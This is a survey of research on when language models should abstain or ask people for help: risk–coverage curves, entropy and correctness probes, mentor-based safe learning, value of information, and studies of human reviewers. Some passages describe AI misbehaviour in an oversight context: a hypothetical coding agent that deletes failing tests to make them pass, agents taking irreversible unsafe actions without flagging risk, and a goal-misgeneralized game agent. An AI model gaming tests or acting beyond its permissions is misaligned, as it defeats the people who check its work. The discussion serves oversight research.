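In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when a risk score is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to weigh mistakes against refusals to answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

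The table below sorts ten invented answers by entropy. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk for a threshold just above each answer's entropy.

| Answer | Entropy (nats) | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | wrong | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.04 | right | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.08 | right | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.12 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | right | 50% | 20% |
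| 6 | 0.35 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.50 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.90 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 1.30 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.90 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.7 nats, the model hands over the last three questions, two of which it gets wrong, and selective risk falls from 30 to 14 per cent, the lowest point on the curve. Lowering the threshold further removes only correct answers, so selective risk rises again, reaching 100 per cent when the model answers only the first question. The model can avoid its error on the first question only by handing over every question, which leaves coverage at zero and selective risk undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

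*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a popular summary of the curve, the area under it. For ten answers this is the average of the last column, here 0.34. The first answer contributes 0.29 because it counts as an error at every level of coverage, while the tenth contributes 0.01. AUROC doesn't give confident errors this extra weight, because swapping a wrong answer with an adjacent right one changes AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. Researchers often subtract the area that a perfect ranking would have, here 0.06, and report the excess.

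### Entropy compared with a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how well entropy works for selective prediction. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). Another language model judged whether each answer was right.

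They tested three scores that they class as entropy-based:

- the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs only one answer;
- semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers;
- the semantic entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues, which avoids the sampling.

None of these is next-token entropy itself. The first is the closest, but it uses only the probability of each chosen token.

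The alternative was a *correctness probe*. It works like the semantic entropy probe, but it learns from answers marked right or wrong and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Phillips and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine the correctness probe with each of the other scores. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA:

| Model | Log-probability | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy + correctness probe |
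|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the correctness probe for Llama and Ministral, a lower one for Qwen, and the same one for Gemma. Combining the two methods raised AUROC for Qwen and Gemma but lowered it for Llama and Ministral. Each test used only about 150 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The poor results for log-probability are less likely to be due to chance, and for Gemma it was no better than guessing.

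Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of these were wrong. An entropy threshold can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so it must accept all the zero-entropy answers or none. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have zero entropy and 9 of those 60 are wrong. The strictest threshold that lets the model answer anything then gives a selective risk of 15 per cent. Accepting more answers lowers this risk only if fewer than 15 per cent of the extra ones are wrong, which is unlikely because their entropy is higher. The correctness probe gave Qwen's zero-entropy answers a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

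Ministral had such a floor on BioASQ. With the entropy-based scores, its selective risk fell below 15 per cent only when it refused nearly every question. Phillips and colleagues also tested how closely a user could hit a target risk. They chose the loosest threshold that met each target on one set of questions, then measured selective risk on another. For targets from 5 to 30 per cent, selective risk missed the target by an average of 18.7 percentage points with log-probability alone and 7.0 with the correctness probe added. With semantic entropy, the average miss was 7.1 points without the probe and 6.1 with it, so the probe mainly made up for the weakness of log-probability, which takes less compute than semantic entropy.

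Averaged over the four models, the combined scores usually ranked answers better and came closer to the targets. But better ranking didn't always lead to better control of risk. For Qwen on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut the excess area from 0.094 to 0.046 but raised the average miss from 4.5 to 7.7 points. On BioASQ, the average miss rose from 19.7 to 38.9 points, although that figure is very uncertain.

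The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, where adding the probe didn't reliably help and lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when a model is usually wrong, and the four models got only 17 to 23 per cent of these questions right. With 700 training questions per model, each probe had at most about 160 correct answers to learn from.

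The experiment covers only short answers, and larger models may behave differently. A correctness probe also needs labelled answers, whereas an entropy trigger needs them only to set its threshold. A language model provided these labels cheaply in the experiment, but people might have to provide them in a specialist field.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested having the model check its own answer, which needs no such training. With average log-probability as the score, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9 per cent of the questions on a science test at an error rate of 10 per cent. Self-checking raised this to 46.3 per cent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, and self-checking did worse than adding up the log-probabilities.

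### What a correctness probe may be detecting

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything like doubt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness, so a probe could predict well using only these. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a program would pass its tests, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the predictor included each question's difficulty.

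This matters less for a trigger than for a theory of what models represent, because a trigger is meant to choose which questions to send to a person, and difficulty is a good reason to send one. But a shortcut may stop working on new material. For example, a probe that has learned to associate long prompts with failure will send people long, easy questions and miss short, hard ones.

### Why more samples don't help

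Repeated sampling estimates how a model spreads its probability over answers, and taking more samples only makes that estimate more accurate. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99. Ten samples have a 90 per cent chance of all repeating that answer. A hundred samples will probably include a different one, but the true entropy is only about 0.06 nats, which is too low to trigger a request at a typical threshold.

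In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. Selecting errors this way makes a low AUROC almost inevitable, because wrong answers with zero entropy can at best tie with right answers, which gives an AUROC of no more than about 0.5.

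Other kinds of score also did worse, which is more informative. Scores based on token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones. Correctness probes held up better, but even those trained and tested on the same question set fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

Tan and colleagues compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that became rarer with size were therefore mostly the ones that entropy catches.

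A second model can help because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues passed one model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Adding this probe improved detection for every model and question set in their main comparison. With probes trained on trivia and tested on science questions, AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

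Post-training can make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but in a separate comparison without it, tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models.

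For selective prediction with a threshold of 0.95, their counts imply that the base version of Qwen3 8B would answer 9 per cent of the questions and get 2.6 per cent of those answers wrong. The tuned version would answer 31 per cent of the questions and get 26 per cent of those answers wrong.

Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong. In 68.4 per cent of cases, the model repeated the same false answer all ten times. They also tried five remedies that don't require retraining, including repeated sampling and an entropy threshold. When required to keep at least 97 per cent of right answers, these removed at most about 8 per cent of confident errors. A system that can send more right answers to people should catch more of the errors. The paper also gives semantic entropy an AUROC of only 0.51 on instruction-tuned models,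 but Phillips and colleagues got 0.82 to 0.88 for three such models on TriviaQA, so the low figure doesn't hold in general.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

A trigger can measure how much an input differs from the model's training data, rather than the spread of the model's output. Suppose a model trained to tell cats from dogs gives a photograph of a fox a 99 per cent probability of being a dog. An entropy trigger wouldn't fire, but one that compares the photograph with the training pictures might.

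*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own text low probability, could be an unreliable sign of quality on unfamiliar inputs. Combining perplexity with a score for unfamiliarity worked much better.

A trigger based on unfamiliarity also misses some confident errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors come from misconceptions that are widespread in the training data. A question about one of these would look familiar to the model. Measuring unfamiliarity is most useful when the main danger is acting in a new situation, the case theorists have studied in most detail.

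### Asking a mentor to avoid irreparable mistakes

Most learning theory assumes a program can try every action and learn from the results, which is unacceptable if one mistake can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that can consult a *mentor*, a helper who shows what they would do. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent aims to make the product of these probabilities nearly as high as the mentor's. Small risks compound in this product, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

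The proof needs two main assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The second is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

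Plaut and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can't stay safe in the worst case. For example, the possible inputs could be divided into many small regions, each with its own safe action that gives no clue to the safe action in any other region. If there are far more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor could have avoided it every time.

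With both assumptions, the following method works:

1. Choose an action using the policies that best match the mentor's past answers.
2. Find the most similar earlier input for which the mentor gave that same action.
3. If even that input is too different, ask the mentor and do what they would do. Otherwise, take the action.

The agent also occasionally asks at random to update its view of the policies. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm any one mistake can do. The agent may ask in step 3 even if it was certain of its choice in step 1.

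As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be nearly as reckless.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. Their limit on the number of questions grows with T as

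T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. If one ignores the constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask on up to 3 per cent of them when n is 1, 53 per cent when n is 10, and 93 per cent when n is 100. With ten dimensions, halving the share would take about four million times as many steps. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask much less often in practice. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.

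Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an earlier approach that doesn't measure similarity. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them as it learns. To choose an action, it considers the most probable models that together hold a set share of its belief, such as 95 per cent, and plans for the worst case among them. To decide whether to ask a mentor for help, it randomly draws one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor. If the mentor would earn more reward in that world than the agent would in its worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also does this whenever its worst-case reward is zero.

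This requires the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities that the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter then prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. (The event does have to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.)

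For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering this model, the worst-case reward for causing the event is always zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks. The required pessimism can be extreme. If that model starts with a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the event requires the agent to consider models that together hold about 99.999999 per cent of the probability. The agent is also impossible to compute except in very simple cases, and the proof gives no limit on how many questions it asks before it starts asking less often.

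### When a model has settled on the wrong aim

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested triggers on an agent that had learned the wrong goal. They trained the agent in the video game CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, but the agent still ran to the right and often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as the helper.

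The entropy trigger and four others based on the agent's action probabilities all did better than no help. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It asked most often at the far wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random did significantly better than all five triggers for the same number of requests, probably because many of the random requests came earlier in the level.

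Triggers based on unfamiliarity did better than entropy, but the best of them only matched random requests. Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and whether the coin was visible. Their further tests suggest that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, in which case a detector that uses this representation can't detect that the coin has moved. They also trained a trigger directly on images from the test levels, which wouldn't be possible in most real uses. It asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't, and it did far better than random requests.

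An entropy trigger misses errors that a model makes confidently, which seriously limits its use for oversight. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and an agent can pursue the wrong aim with little uncertainty. Suppose a coding agent has learned to make tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. It may put nearly all its probability on the delete command, so it would delete the tests without asking for feedback. The same agent might ask what to name a file, and a supervisor who saw only requests like that would think the agent was careful about details.

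*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that the AI agents it studied on long tasks took 97 per cent of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and that 75 per cent of the unsafe actions were irreversible. The 97 per cent figure is based on what the agents wrote, not on their entropy, which may sometimes have been high. Still, the findings are a reason to require approval for irreversible actions however certain the agent is, and to check some of its other actions at random.

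## Setting the threshold by the costs of asking and of being wrong

Decision theory derives the threshold from the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake. The score alone doesn't determine it, even if it ranks answers well. A hospital and a pub quiz team could use the same model with the same error rate, but the hospital should have it ask a person far more often.

### The one-step rule

Suppose a model has an answer ready and can either give it or ask a helper. Let *b* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *q* the probability that the helper's answer is right, *c* the cost of asking and *L* the loss from a wrong answer, with both costs in the same unit. If the model answers alone, the expected loss is (1 − b)L. If it asks and uses the helper's answer, the expected loss is c + (1 − q)L. Asking is better when

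c + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L

which simplifies to

b < q − c/L

| Case | q | c | L | Ask when b is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good helper, costly mistakes | 0.95 | 5 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Weaker helper | 0.70 | 5 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Cheaper mistakes | 0.95 | 5 | 10 | 0.45 |
| A mistake costs no more than a question | 0.95 | 5 | 5 | never |

A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right should ask the good helper, because answering alone has an expected loss of 20 and asking has an expected loss of 10. It shouldn't ask the weaker helper, because that would raise the expected loss to 35. The rule doesn't account for anything the model might learn from the reply beyond the current answer.

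The rule doesn't include entropy, so someone has to estimate *b* from entropy using labelled outcomes, for example with a logistic regression like *AdaDec*'s. If a model's log-odds of being right at entropy H are 3 − 2H, a threshold of 0.90 on *b* corresponds to 0.40 nats, and a threshold of 0.65 to 1.19 nats. If another model's log-odds are 1 − 2H, that model is right only 73 per cent of the time even at zero entropy, so it should consult the good helper about everything.

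The cost rule compares *b* with a probability calculated from the costs, so it needs calibration as well as discrimination, whereas a threshold found by trial and error needs only discrimination.

### Asking before the answer is finished

A model can also ask for help partway through an answer. This avoids the work of finishing a bad one, but the model has less evidence when it decides whether to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses this choice for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger model at any token.

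Here *b* is the probability that the finished answer will be right, given signals such as token entropy so far. Shaikh updates its log-odds after every token:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(f₁(e) / f₀(e))

where *e* is the latest signal, f₁(e) is how common that signal is in answers that turn out right, and f₀(e) is how common it is in answers that turn out wrong. Suppose the model usually gets 60 per cent of tasks right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next token's entropy is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1 and *b* to 33 per cent. A second such token lowers *b* to 14 per cent.

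The update assumes that the signals are independent given whether the answer is right. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real text. For example, one unfamiliar name can raise the entropy of several tokens in a row, and the update would count the same evidence several times.

If the answer has T tokens and each costs κ to write, the one-step threshold at token *t* becomes

q − c/L + (T − t)κ/L

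It starts high because handing over early avoids generating many tokens. But it leaves out the option of writing one more token and then deciding.

In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.90, *L* is 1, *c* is 0.15 and each token written adds 0.002 to the loss. Suppose *b* is 0.60. Handing over has an expected loss of 0.25, while finishing alone has an expected loss of 0.40 before counting the remaining tokens. Now suppose the next token will move *b* to either 0.95 or 0.25, with equal probability. If *b* rises, the model can finish with an expected loss of about 0.05, and if it falls, the model can hand over for 0.25. The average is 0.15 plus a small amount for the tokens written. Waiting is therefore better than handing over at once, even though the average *b* is still 0.60, because the model can choose after seeing which way *b* moves.

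*Optimal stopping* accounts for this value of waiting. The calculation starts at the last token, where the one-step rule is correct because no more evidence can arrive. It then works backwards, comparing the cost of handing over at each token with the average cost of continuing and making the best choice later. Shaikh proves that, under the independence assumption, the best policy at each token is a threshold on *b*, which can change from token to token.

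For simulated answers of 40 tokens, the threshold rose gradually from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the last token. The penalty for each extra token was so small that the model should hand over early only if its answer was almost certain to be wrong. When the penalty was ten times as large, the threshold was about 1 for the first 20 tokens, so the model should hand over immediately.

| Rule in the simulation | Right answers | Cost of tokens and handovers |
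|---|---|---|
| One-step | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The one-step rule handed over 62 per cent of tasks at the first token. A constant threshold did nearly as well as optimal stopping, but Shaikh had to find it by trying different values, whereas the optimal schedule is derived from the costs of asking and of being wrong.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

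An error in *b* does harm only when it puts *b* on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, *L* is 100, and a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an estimated *b* of 0.92. The model answers alone, with an expected loss of 20, when asking would have reduced it to 10. Shaikh proves that at the one-step threshold the average extra loss is at most *L* times the average error in *b*. Here, an average error of 0.05 could add up to 5 to the average loss per question, which equals the cost of asking.

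Shaikh concludes that improving *b* matters more than improving the decision rule. In the simulation, giving 30 per cent of wrong answers the signals of right ones lowered accuracy from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent, so the system asked for help less often even though it was making more mistakes.

### A test with two code models

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short Python tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder could hand over to the 7-billion-parameter version, rather than to a person, and unit tests checked the programs. A logistic regression estimated *b* from running averages of token entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the two most probable tokens. The threshold was constant, so the experiment didn't test optimal stopping.

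Shaikh had published three predictions before running it:

1. *Handing over midway gives better accuracy for the same cost than existing methods.* This held against a system that let the small model finish every answer before choosing which to hand over. Reaching 75 per cent accuracy took 30 per cent fewer tokens. Shaikh didn't test the other method named in the prediction, which chooses a model before either starts writing.
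2. *The estimate b separates right from wrong answers better as the answer gets longer.* This held, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. Entropy at single points was less dependable. Between about 25 and 55 per cent of the way through, the difference between right and wrong answers nearly vanished and briefly reversed.
3. *The advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse.* Shaikh didn't test this on real models.

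The token count gives both models' tokens equal weight, although the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. The saving in money could therefore be quite different from the saving in tokens.

At one setting, the small model handed over 37 per cent of tasks, which raised accuracy from 62.3 to 74.7 per cent. Handing over the same share at random should raise it to about 69 per cent, so a little under half of the improvement came from choosing which tasks to hand over.

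The results also show that a single value of *q* can be misleading. The larger model solved 80.9 per cent of all tasks, but by Shaikh's counts it solved about 96 per cent of the tasks the small model got right and 56 per cent of those the small model got wrong. With *c* at 5 and *L* at 100, the average accuracy gives a threshold of 0.76, but the threshold would be 0.85 if the two separate rates held at every value of *b*. Asking is worthwhile more often than the average suggests because the larger model rarely fails on tasks the small model got right.

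### Value of information

The one-step rule treats all mistakes as equally costly. A more general approach is to calculate a question's *value of information*, which is how much the reply would improve the action on average. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents:

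1. Find the action with the highest expected utility now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is.
2. For each possible reply, update the probabilities and find the best action again.
3. Average the utilities from step 2, weighting each by the probability of its reply, and subtract the utility from step 1.
4. Ask the question with the highest value if that value exceeds its cost. Otherwise, act.

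A question can have no value even when entropy is high. Suppose a medical assistant gives each of four mild viral infections a probability of 0.25, which is an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the advice for all four is to rest and drink fluids, knowing which one the patient has wouldn't change the advice, so the value of asking is zero.

Asking can also be worthwhile when entropy is low. An agent that is 99 per cent sure which of two folders to delete has an entropy of only 0.06 nats. If deleting the wrong one would cost $10,000, the expected loss from not asking is $100, so a question that costs $5 is well worth asking.

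*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds permission to the calculation. A reply has positive information value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. An agent may still need a user's consent even when it is certain what the user wants.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with simulated users on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A language model estimated the probabilities and predicted the replies. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the agent kept asking about a patient past the point where a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

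The main alternative was to ask until the confidence figure written by the model passed a threshold. Value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the net utilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
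| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest question cost, the best policy was never to ask. With accurate probabilities, the method shouldn't do worse than that on average, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found the models less well calibrated on diagnosis than on animals. They call the method parameter-free because it needs no tuned threshold, but it does need numbers for the cost of a question and the value of success. These were supplied in the experiment, but a real user usually doesn't provide them.

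The loss from a mistake also depends on how easily someone can correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that asking first isn't always efficient when users can correct the assistant afterwards with little effort. In the one-step rule, if a correction reduces the loss from 100 to 10, the threshold with the good helper falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

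People seem to weigh similar things when they decide whether to ask. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenarios such as a bartender hearing "What drinks do you have?" Uncertainty about what the customer wanted made participants more likely to ask when there were eight drinks to list. When there were only four, which were easy to list in full, uncertainty had no detectable effect.

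In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask about an unclear instruction. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Making the consequences of a mistake worse added about 4 points. The situations were imagined, so participants never faced those consequences or annoyed anyone with a question.

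### Helpers who make mistakes, decline or get tired

Classical active learning assumes that there is only one helper, who is never wrong, always answers, and charges the same for every question. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) drop these four assumptions in *Proactive learning*, and their approach chooses the question and the helper together.

The one-step rule can include reluctance. Suppose a helper replies with probability *r*, and the model has to answer alone if no reply comes. If the request costs *c* either way, asking is worthwhile when

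b < q − c/(rL)

With the good helper, a reply rate of 50 per cent lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, and one of 10 per cent lowers it to 0.45. If asking has a cost only when the helper replies, the reply rate doesn't change the threshold.

When several people are willing to help, the best one to ask is the one with the highest q − c/L, where q is the probability that the person is right, c is the cost of asking them and L is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a specialist is right 98 per cent of the time and costs 20 to ask, while a colleague is right 90 per cent of the time and costs 5. The colleague is the better choice if a mistake costs 100, but the specialist is better if it costs 1,000.

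Later work deals with labellers whose accuracy isn't known in advance. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates each labeller's accuracy while choosing what to ask them. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* plans a sequence of requests under a fixed budget, since spending on one question leaves less for the next.

A helper's accuracy can also fall as requests accumulate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. Their system uses each image and the number of cases the expert has already handled to decide whether to hand the image over. On four image datasets, its accuracy, averaged over different workloads, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best method that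 ignored fatigue.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts. As a check, they used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. Their system still did best, though the test used images of colon tissue, not mammograms, and the expert's mistakes were still simulated. If *q* fell by the same amount, the one-step threshold with *c* at 5 and *L* at 100 would drop from 0.73 to 0.61 during the session. Early requests also do hidden harm by making the expert less accurate on later cases.

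### Evidence from people who supervise AI

Several 2026 studies looked at real people reviewing or approving the work of AI agents. None used an entropy trigger, but they are relevant to how *q* might change when a system asks often.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Reviewers seem to have become less careful, but the code may also have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality.

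Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This rules out a general loosening of standards, but it fits either habituation or better agents. Approval of the agents' code rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is better evidence for habituation, because the date should have mattered more if the agents had simply been improving.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. These reports can't show how common either problem is, because people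 rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. A third relied on a model to review actions automatically.

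Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once the time to write them was included. The share of unwanted actions blocked was also 20 percentage points lower with rules than with individual approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the difference in blocking. Still, asking at the right moment helps little if the person then approves the wrong action.

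### Cheaper responses to high entropy

Before interrupting a person, a model can often search for the missing information, revise its answer or start again. In the model by Wang and colleagues, a failed search never makes the next one more likely to succeed, so repeated searching eventually becomes worse than asking.

Revision also has diminishing returns. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models that repeatedly revised their own output. Each round improved quality less than the one before, while the cost grew steadily. Stopping at an optimised threshold did better than using a fixed number of rounds.

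Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use rising entropy to decide when to rewrite a conversation. Models often do worse when a user gives instructions in pieces over several messages than when the same instructions arrive together. ERGO responds in four steps:

1. Compute the average token entropy of the model's latest reply and subtract that of the previous reply.
2. If the increase exceeds a threshold, have the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as one clear prompt.
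3. Give this prompt to a fresh copy of the model with no conversation history.
4. Continue the conversation from the new prompt and reply.

Khalid and colleagues base the threshold on each model's success rate, not on the costs of asking and of being wrong. They ran each model on about 80 messages from arithmetic problems and recorded how much entropy rose with each one. They then set the threshold at a percentile of those increases close to the model's success rate on such problems, so a model that solves about 90 per cent of them gets the 90th percentile. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o, and each model's threshold stayed the same across tasks.

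They tested ERGO on coding, database queries, commands to other software, captions for tables, and arithmetic. A program played the user and revealed one piece of the instructions at a time. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions at once | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Instructions in pieces | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Pieces, repeating all earlier ones each time | 54.0 | 57.4 |
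| Pieces, with ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

The resets may not explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o had about one reset per 51 messages, and a conversation had about six messages. If that rate is the average over all the conversations, at most 12 per cent of them had a reset, which could raise the average score by no more than 12 points, but the reported gain is 24. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have contributed. Except for captions, a conversation also counted as a success if any reply in it was right, although a real user might not know which reply to trust.

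Comparing entropy-based resets with resets at random and at fixed intervals is a better test of entropy. With Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task, entropy-based resets raised accuracy on commands to other software by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for fixed-interval ones. There were also fewer entropy-based resets. On database queries, they raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for fixed-interval resets, but there were 96 of them instead of 44, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

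Resetting too often can make results worse. When Khalid and colleagues lowered Llama's threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy caused a reset, the results were no better on any task and sometimes worse. Each rewrite can lose details, and Llama had trouble rewriting large tables. Its caption score fell slightly with ERGO, from 13.3 to 12.3.

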